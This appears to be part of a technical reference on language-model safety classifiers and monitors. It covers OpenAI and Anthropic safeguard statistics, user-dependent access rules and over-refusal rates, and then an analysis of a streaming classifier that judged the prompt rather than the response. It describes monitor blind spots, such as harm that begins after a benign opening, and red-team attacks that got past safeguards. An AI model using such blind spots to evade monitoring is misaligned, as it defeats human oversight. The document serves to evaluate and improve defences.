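On text resembling real traffic, the topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology content with a precision of 73.7%. A false alarm only sends the content to the reasoning monitor. The monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%, so for every 100 restricted items in its test, it caught about 84 and wrongly flagged about 46 permitted ones. OpenAI does not give the number of permitted items in the test, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

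That test was deliberately difficult. It included attacks that an earlier monitor had missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use, all labelled by biology experts. Recall would probably be higher on more typical restricted responses, but precision could be lower in real traffic, where restricted responses are rarer.

### Recall on prompts and on responses

By July 2026, the two-stage system also covered chemical weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an addition for higher-risk cases in the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. When probes like the one Anthropic uses detect signs that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system stops showing new text while a separate check reviews the content. The system then either blocks the response or resumes it, so a false alarm from the probes delays the answer rather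 than blocking it.

OpenAI reports recall for the two-stage system separately for prompts and for responses, which it calls generations:

| Subject | Prompt | Response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The card doesn't define "overall". Each overall figure is higher than the corresponding figures for prompts and responses, so it can't be their average. Presumably an example counts as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the response. If so, checking the prompt as well as the response adds 5.1 percentage points in biology but only 0.8 in cybersecurity. If misses on prompts and responses were independent, the overall figures would be about 99% and 95%. The reported figures are lower, so exchanges that get past the prompt check tend to get past the response check too, especially in cybersecurity.

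The test set combines borderline and high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators found, and synthetic examples. The table includes no false-positive rate, so it does not show how many permitted responses OpenAI blocks to reach this recall.

Recall on a fixed test set is also a poor measure of how well a classifier withstands a determined attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds, and in every round it found attacks that worked across many cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. Its testers could read the exact policy and the monitor's reasoning, which outsiders can't. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported attacks, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

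### One response, different users

A working demonstration of a software flaw can help a defender decide how urgently to fix it or help an attacker break in, and the text alone doesn't determine which will happen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) handles such content by making the rule depend on the user. Ordinary users can't get help with large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities or with chaining several exploits. In biology, the restrictions cover work such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or scaling up a restricted process.

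Qualified security researchers and life-sciences organizations can apply to separate access programmes. Monitoring continues for both groups, and the most dangerous categories remain restricted. Anthropic's 2025 report described a broader exemption, which removed the real-time classifiers' restrictions on responses.

OpenAI tested how often its models completed security tasks with ordinary safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, an access level for verified defenders:

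| Task and model | Ordinary safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited, GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences, GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The same models could do most of this work once the safeguards allowed it. The figures don't separate blocks by classifiers from refusals by the model. Daybreak Blue is also still quite restricted, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity work.

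OpenAI's reasoning monitor assigns a response to a category, so the system can apply different rules to the same category for different groups of users. A classifier trained only on the labels "permitted" and "restricted" would need a separate version for each group. Information about the user has to come from the account, because neither the prompt nor the response can prove that the user is a security researcher.

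OpenAI also gives accounts that it considers high-risk a model that refuses most dual-use cybersecurity work. Users it believes to be under 18 get stricter limits on sexual content, material related to eating disorders, and other subjects.

Anthropic's cybersecurity rules also depend on which model is answering. Claude Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Claude Opus 5 comes closer to Mythos 5, and its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, compares its default safeguards to those of Claude Fable 5. The same response could therefore be permitted from one Claude model and restricted from another. Looser rules for a weaker model are reasonable if it rarely writes a working exploit, but a classifier trained for one model's policy may give the wrong verdicts under another's. In biology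 and chemistry, by contrast, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5.

According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, all users can also ask Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in *source code*, the form in which programmers write software, but the safeguards block the same search in *compiled binaries*, the form in which companies usually distribute it. The idea is that developers have their own source code, while someone with only the binary is more likely to be an attacker. A classifier can detect whether an exchange involves source code or a binary, but not who owns the software. The rule still gets some cases wrong, because anyone can read the source code of open-source programs, and defenders often have to examine binaries to study malware. Vetted users can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have blocks lifted. Like Anthropic's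 earlier system, the safeguards run as a cascade that starts with a probe.

### Wrongly blocked work

When Anthropic introduced its 2025 safeguards, it acknowledged that they might occasionally affect legitimate queries. OpenAI acknowledged a similar risk with ChatGPT agent, whose monitor it had tuned for high recall even though this lowered its precision. Sixteen red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tested ChatGPT agent, and 25 of their 179 submissions reported that it was too cautious in safe conversations about biology. This proportion is not an error rate, because the testers spent most of their effort trying to get dangerous answers.

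SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, compared the newest models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with their safeguards on, using both requests they should refuse and benign ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Astra therefore answered about half as many harmful requests as Sol but wrongly refused nearly five times as many benign ones. SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals, so the results reflect the combined behavior of each model and its classifiers.

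A model can refuse many benign requests even without a classifier. In OpenAI's test of biology prompts, which excludes the classifiers, GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of benign requests, GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%, and Astra about 2%. When a product won't answer a biology question, the fix may therefore be to change the model's training rather than the classifier's threshold.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI says that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Because this activity is only potentially harmful, the figure does not show how much of the additional blocked activity was legitimate. The company acknowledged that the safeguards could cause friction for benign users and added an option to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that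 the company warned of similar mistakes before Astra's release.

Anthropic also switches users to a weaker model, an Opus model, when a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 flags work on developing advanced language models. It changed the safeguard to do this after the system card first appeared. The user still gets an answer, so a wrong flag does less harm, although the answer may be worse.

If an account is flagged repeatedly, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, apply stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the user. An automated system reviews these accounts first, and people examine some of them. OpenAI calls this a coarse tool and says it expanded its trusted access programmes because the system may flag valuable defensive work.

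### Restricted responses that nobody flags

When a classifier misses a restricted response, nothing distinguishes that response from ordinary traffic, so Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers on conversations afterwards, when they can take longer and use more computation. It also pays outsiders to report attacks and hires companies to watch public forums and black markets. Its 2025 report does not give the number of missed responses that any of these methods found.

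OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce content that violates its general policies. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy and about 70 would violate the policy on sexual content. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. The automatic labels may be less precise for such rare content, and the estimate covers only text conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

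These forecasts describe responses before any classifier acts, so they are not miss rates, but they can be used to estimate how much work it would take to measure one. At 8.6 per 100,000, a person reading random replies would have to read about 11,600 to find one case of harassment. If a classifier caught 95% of those cases, a person reading only the replies it passed would have to read about 230,000 to find one it missed. A stronger model can do most of that reading, but the developer then learns only about the misses that the stronger model detects.

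## Testing whether a classifier reads the response or only the prompt, November 2026

If the prompt predicts most of the labels, an exchange classifier can score well while largely ignoring the response. Lenin and colleagues, at Astroware AI, report this problem in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, a streaming output classifier with 0.8 billion parameters. They tested for it with matched pairs, each consisting of a permitted and a restricted response to the same prompt.

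### A shortcut despite correct labels

HaloGuard 2.0 reads a short policy statement, the prompt and the response so far, and gives a score at every token of the response. The released version flags a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70. The single-token rule can catch a harmful answer of only a word or two, and the two-token rule catches harm that builds up gradually.

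The first training set has 478,532 responses, of which 144,721 are unsafe. The labels describe the response alone. For each unsafe response, a judge quoted the first passage that made it unsafe. The *onset* is the start of that passage. In 141,599 cases, or 97.8%, the onset was the first token. The models that wrote these responses had received reduced safety training and usually began answering at once.

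In such data, the correct score almost never changes partway through a response. A classifier can set its score at the start, when it has processed little except the prompt, and keep that score to the end. Lenin and colleagues conclude that it can lower its loss by scoring the prompt.

The prompt alone would not have been enough to predict the label, however. The harmful prompts in the training set have 264,059 responses. Even if these included every unsafe response in the set, 45% of them would still be safe. A classifier could do much better by also reading the opening words, because "I can't help with that" and "Sure, here are the steps" usually reveal the label. A classifier trained on this data therefore probably learns the shortcut of judging the prompt and the opening together.

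### The matched-pair test

The test set has 332 pairs and shares no prompts with the training data. In each pair, the unsafe response starts with permitted text and turns harmful partway through, while its safe twin stays permitted throughout. The table compares the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 with two imaginary classifiers, one that reads only the prompt and one that never makes a mistake:

| Responses flagged | HaloGuard 2.0, first version | Approximate number of pairs | Prompt-only classifier | Perfect classifier |
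|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe one | 13.9% | 46 | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 45.8% | 152 | Some pairs | 0% |
| Neither | 40.4% | 134 | All other pairs | 0% |
| Only the safe one | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Lenin and colleagues draw their conclusion partly from the last row, but this inference is invalid. They argue that a classifier that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards, so one that never does must be judging the prompt, which the twins share. But a perfect classifier would never get a pair backwards either.

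The zero is evidence that the classifier used information from the responses. A prompt-only classifier would treat the twins alike in every pair, but this one separated the twins in 46 pairs, always in the right direction. If those differences had been random, about half of them would have gone the other way.

The other results are evidence of a shortcut. The classifier treated the twins alike in 86% of pairs. It flagged about 60% of the unsafe responses but also about 46% of the safe ones. On the unsafe responses, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the onset, when the text was still permitted. These early flags were poor forecasts of where a response was heading, because about three-quarters of the unsafe responses that the classifier flagged had a safe twin that it flagged too.

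Even these results do not show that the classifier relies on the prompt. The twins also share a topic and probably much of their vocabulary, and their openings may be similar, so a classifier that relied on any of these would produce the same pattern. The pairs with no flag may instead reflect the training data, in which late onsets were so rare that the classifier had little chance to learn to change its verdict. Counting flags also hides differences in the scores. If the twins' highest scores were 0.8 and 0.1 and the threshold was 0.9, the pair would count as treated alike despite the large difference in scores.

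Results from a later, intermediate version suggest more directly that the classifier was relying on the prompt. That version raised 37.4% of its false flags within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, the score was 0.59 on permitted responses that it later flagged and 0.24 on those it did not. Lenin and colleagues write that this gap can only come from the prompt. The classifier has also read one token of the response by then, perhaps "Sure" or "I", but one token is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

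### Building corrective pairs

The labels already did not depend on the prompt, so Lenin and colleagues changed the examples. They collected the classifier's errors on an internal test set and six public benchmarks, and sorted them into types. These included flags triggered by the prompt, harmless uses of alarming words ("coke" for the drink), responses that refuse and then comply, subtle help with everyday crimes, and very short harmful answers. They then generated 106,043 new responses based on these types, about half of them unsafe.

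The new set pairs every safe response with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt with similar vocabulary and length but gives harmful help.

The same model writes both twins, which removes differences in style that could reveal the label. Ordinary training sets often contain such differences. In the first HaloGuard 2.0 set, the refusals came from well-aligned models and the harmful answers from models with reduced safety training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes using base models to write unsafe responses, because finished chat models rarely write them.

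Of the unsafe responses, 51.2% begin with harmless text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. The model writes the harmless part and the harmful continuation separately, so the team knows exactly where the harm begins. A classifier that never changes its initial label will mislabel part of every such response. An independent judge checks both labels before a pair enters the training set.

The loss gives extra weight to the tokens around the onset:

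loss = Σ *w*ₜ · CE(*y*ₜ, *p*ₜ) / Σ *w*ₜ.

CE is the cross-entropy at token *t*, where *p*ₜ is the score and the label *y*ₜ is 0 before the onset and 1 from the onset on. The weight *w*ₜ is λ for tokens within 16 positions of the onset and 1 for all others. In the corrective stage, λ is 3. If a 400-token response turns harmful at token 120, the 33 tokens around that point have 21% of the total weight instead of 8%.

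The first stage used the same loss with a λ of 5, but the extra weight applies only to responses that change from safe to unsafe. About one response in 150 did so in the first training set, so the weighting could do little to prevent the shortcut.

### Two attempts that failed

Before settling on this design, the team tried relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding any unsafe twins. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the classifier still relied on the subject of the conversation and began to treat whole topics as safe.

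The team also tried twins from different models. Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to style, because the classifier could learn which model had written the safe twin.

If they are right, the matched-pair test has the same weakness, because recognizing a model's style could raise accuracy on the held-out pairs only if the twins in those pairs also differed in style. The team built the test pairs with the same pipeline as the corrective data, and acknowledges that this favours classifiers trained on that data. A classifier could therefore score 88% on the test partly by recognizing the style of the pipeline's output.

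Lenin and colleagues do not report pair accuracy for the version they released, so their results don't show how much of the shortcut remains.

### Averaging two classifiers

To apply the corrections, the team trained a copy of the first classifier on the new responses alone. The released classifier averages the two sets of weights:

θ(released) = ½ θ(first) + ½ θ(corrected).

The corrected classifier relied less on the prompt and on alarming words, but its scores were bunched together, so no single threshold separated permitted from restricted responses as well as before. Averaging restored the spread of scores and kept most of the corrections. A single classifier trained from scratch on both datasets worked less well. Its average F1 in an earlier round of experiments was 70.7, below the first classifier's 72.8.

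Averaging also makes the classifier worse at detecting harm that begins partway through a response. In the same kind of early experiment, the equal average had an F1 of 81.0 and an *onset recall* of 47.6%, while the corrected classifier alone had an F1 of 76.3 and an onset recall of 72.6%. The report does not define onset recall, but it appears to be the share of mid-response onsets that the classifier catches. (Elsewhere the report gives the corrected classifier an F1 of 69.1, possibly from a different round.)

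Equal averaging raised F1 by about five points but lowered onset recall by 25 points. The benchmark results do not show this drop because F1 does not measure timing. Lenin and colleagues suggest giving the corrected classifier more weight in services where early detection matters more.

### Current scores on response benchmarks

The table shows F1 in percent on the six benchmarks, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The last row is calculated from the share of unsafe responses in the test sets that Lenin and colleagues used:

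| Classifier | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest-Response | Aegis2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 62.9 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 52.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.5 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 84.3 | 67.6 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 83.1 | 76.4 | 81.0 |
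| WildGuard 7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| Shieldstral 3B | 87.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3Guard generative 8B | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 86.1 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, first version | 91.6 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 58.9 | 72.8 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, released | 96.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 29.8 | 65.3 | 28.6 | 55.7 |

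The corrective stage raised HaloGuard 2.0's average from 72.8 to 83.6. The largest gains were on XSTest-Response and WildGuardTest, where removing a prompt shortcut should help most because most of the responses are safe and many of them answer alarming prompts. On WildGuardTest, the false-positive rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, while the false-negative rate rose slightly to 30.1%.

Lenin and colleagues attribute the English gain mainly to fewer false positives, which fell from 1,465 to 912 across the six benchmarks. But their error rates imply that misses fell by more, from about 1,810 to 1,170. Because the corrective data also targeted several errors unrelated to the prompt, the rise in F1 does not show how much the shortcut had lowered it.

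HaloGuard 2.0 is much smaller than the classifiers with similar averages, but its lead over them is doubtful. Before rounding, its average is only 0.06 points higher than the generative Qwen3Guard's. It scores well above the others on HarmBench and SafeRLHF but trails the best of them on the remaining four benchmarks. The team ran only HaloGuard 2.0 and copied the other scores from the reports on Qwen3Guard and *Shieldstral*, so the results are comparable only if all the evaluations used the same examples and labels.

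Lenin and colleagues' versions of HarmBench and SafeRLHF may differ from those used in other papers. Their HarmBench set has 400 responses, while *FanarGuard* (2025), which describes a moderation filter for Arabic-language models, lists 602. On SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 scores 45.2 in the table above but 89 in both *FanarGuard* and Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). The generative Qwen3Guard scores 70.5 on Lenin and colleagues' version, where flagging every response would score 71.1, but it scores 90 in Ant Group's tests. Without SafeRLHF, HaloGuard 2.0 averages 84.0 and the generative Qwen3Guard averages 86.2.

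The comparison also leaves out StreamGuard, whose average of 81.9 reduces HaloGuard 2.0's lead among streaming classifiers from 2.6 points to 1.7.

### Choices made on the test data

Lenin and colleagues chose the HaloGuard 2.0 thresholds that worked best on the benchmarks themselves. To see how much this inflated the result, they split each benchmark in half, chose thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. The average fell from 83.6 to 83.3, a small drop, but enough to put HaloGuard 2.0 behind the generative Qwen3Guard.

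The corrective data is a larger concern, because the team designed it around errors on the same six benchmarks. The team excluded copies and near-copies of the test items, but the classifier still trained on the kinds of response it had misclassified. Splitting the benchmarks in half does not correct for this, since the errors came from both halves. A benchmark whose errors were not used to design the data would give a fairer estimate of the improvement.

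The benchmarks are also a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. Across all six, HaloGuard 2.0 flags 14.3% of the safe responses. If it did the same in traffic where one response in 1,000 was restricted, as in the example at the start of this reference, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The benchmarks contain unusually many difficult safe responses, so the rate on everyday conversations should be lower, but Lenin and colleagues do not measure it.

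The authors work for the company that built the classifier, and no outside group has yet repeated the pair test. Astroware AI has released the model's weights, so others can run it on pairs from a different source.

The company also released a multilingual version, trained on 1,055,192 responses in 17 languages. Its average F1 is 83.1 on PolyGuardPrompts, a test in the same languages, compared with 78.1 for the best Qwen3Guard model. Its scores are much lower in Thai (73.9) and Hindi (64.2). The multilingual training set has no onsets, so the classifier learned from unsafe responses labelled as harmful from the first token, which is the condition Lenin and colleagues blame for the English shortcut. The classifier was also trained in a corrective stage on data based on its PolyGuardPrompts errors, but this mainly helped by reducing misses, which fell 76%. The report includes no pair test for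 this version.

### Mislabelled and disputed test items

Some of a classifier's benchmark errors are mistakes in the benchmark. Lenin and colleagues compared 3,107 errors by an intermediate version with their constitution:

| Cause | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier was wrong | 66.6% | 2,070 |
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 19.4% | 600 |
| The benchmark follows a different policy | 18.1% | 560 |

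The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes. A policy disagreement can arise, for example, because HaloGuard 2.0's policy permits an insulting response that gives no harmful help, while BeaverTails lists offensive language among its harms.

The 600 or so mislabelled items make up about 5% of the 12,347 responses in the six benchmarks. The real number could be higher, because the team checked only the items where its classifier and the label disagreed, and would have missed any that both got wrong. The audit also relies on the company's own constitution and judgement, so it can't establish a corrected score. With labels this uncertain, differences of a few tenths of a point between classifiers are not meaningful.

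The team removed mislabelled items and policy disagreements before using the errors to design new training data. Otherwise, the corrective stage would have trained the classifier to repeat the benchmarks' mistakes.

### Prompt scores and response scores

HaloGuard 1.0 has an F1 of 95.9% on the prompts in WildGuardTest, and HaloGuard 2.0 has an F1 of 71.9% on the responses. Lenin and colleagues take the gap as a sign that responses are harder to classify, but the two scores come from different models. HaloGuard 1.0 reads the whole prompt before writing its verdict, and the team trained it on more than twice as many examples as HaloGuard 2.0. HaloGuard 2.0 has to judge unfinished text and can't withdraw a flag after reading the rest.

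Only 16.7% of the responses in WildGuardTest are unsafe, which also reduces F1. If half the responses were unsafe, HaloGuard 2.0 would have an F1 of about 80% with the same false-positive and false-negative rates. The labels may also be less reliable, since WildGuardTest's annotators agreed only moderately about which responses were harmful.

Classifiers that handle both prompts and responses allow a fairer comparison. Each cell gives the prompt F1 followed by the response F1:

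| Classifier | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | Aegis2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 and 2.0 | 95.9 / 71.9 | 98.7 / 96.4 | 87.9 / 83.5 |
| Qwen3Guard generative 8B | 88.9 / 78.9 | 100.0 / 87.2 | 86.1 / 86.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 88.9 / 75.4 | 98.9 / 86.3 | 80.7 / 83.2 |

On WildGuardTest, the gap is 10 to 13.5 points for a single model, roughly half the HaloGuard gap. The HarmBench prompt scores mean little, because the benchmark consists of harmful requests and a program that flagged every prompt would do very well. On Aegis2.0, Qwen3Guard does equally well on prompts and responses, and WildGuard does better on responses. Responses are therefore not always harder to classify than prompts, and the difference depends on the test set.

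### Other tests of the same shortcut

*SingProbe Technical Report* describes the same weakness in public safety data. Most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, so a classifier can appear accurate by reacting to the prompt or to a few early words. The Ant Group team built a benchmark, SingStreamBench, to expose this. One group of examples pairs unsafe requests with safe refusals, and another follows harmless openings with harmless text. Others put background information, disclaimers or answers to harmless questions before the unsafe part. The main set has 210 hand-checked examples.

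The team scored classifiers by the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, where 50% is guessing. It used both SingStreamBench and FineHarm, an older dataset with token labels:

| Classifier | FineHarm | SingStreamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict | 95.5% | 86.8% |
| Probe with equal weight on every token | 94.7% | 91.8% |
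| Probe with a reproduction of Anthropic's weighting | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| SingProbe | 95.5% | 96.0% |

All four do about equally well on FineHarm, but Qwen3Guard-Stream drops almost nine points on SingStreamBench. Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers labeled the first unsafe token, so token labels alone may not prevent the problem. However, the scores combine all the groups of examples, so they do not show whether the prompt, the opening or something else caused the drop.

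The three probes read the same guarded model and use the same architecture and training data, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss. The two losses that put more weight on high-scoring tokens did better on SingStreamBench than the one that weights all tokens equally. HaloGuard 2.0's developers changed the data and the model's weights together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two changes. However, SingProbe has an advantage on SingStreamBench because the same team built both.

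When Mishra and colleagues withheld the response from their trained classifiers, four of the five still had an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 with the response. Their AUPRC on the prompt alone was 0.38 to 0.51, far above the 0.036 expected from guessing. They could therefore achieve much of their measured performance from the prompt alone.

By contrast, after the same training, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.885 with the response and 0.052 without it. The training data therefore does not fully determine whether a classifier relies on the prompt. Mishra and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard depends more on the response because it was originally designed to classify both inputs and outputs, but WildGuard was too, and it still did well on the prompt alone.

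Withholding the response is a weaker test than using a matched pair. It shows that a classifier can use the prompt when it has nothing else, but not that the prompt overrides the response when both are present. Mishra and colleagues' data could also support a matched-pair test, because 491 of their prompts received both permitted and restricted responses. However, those responses come from different models, so the test would reintroduce the differences in style that misled the early version of HaloGuard 2.0.

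The same classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full AUPRC after reading 30% of the response, and four of them made most of their improvement within the first 10%. So in ordinary data, the opening words provide much of the information needed to predict the label. This supports the idea that HaloGuard 2.0's first version used the opening of the response as well as the prompt.

A standard benchmark may not penalize a classifier for reading only the prompt. *HoloAegis* (2026) tested how well a small classifier could predict BeaverTails' response labels from the prompt or from the response. On average, it ranked an unsafe item above a safe one 88.5% of the time with the prompt and 89.9% with the response. The prompt worked slightly better for sexual content. The largest difference was for illegal acts, at 79.8% with the prompt and 83.4% with the response. A stronger classifier might get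 more from the responses, but these results suggest that a good BeaverTails score is weak evidence that a classifier reads them.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) kept the response the same and added retrieved documents to the context, as search-based chatbots do. The added documents sometimes changed output classifiers' verdicts. Of 50 changed verdicts examined for responses to safe queries, 62% had changed for the worse. This shows that text outside the response can distort the score. However, retrieved documents are not the user's prompt, and a document can sometimes legitimately change what a response means.
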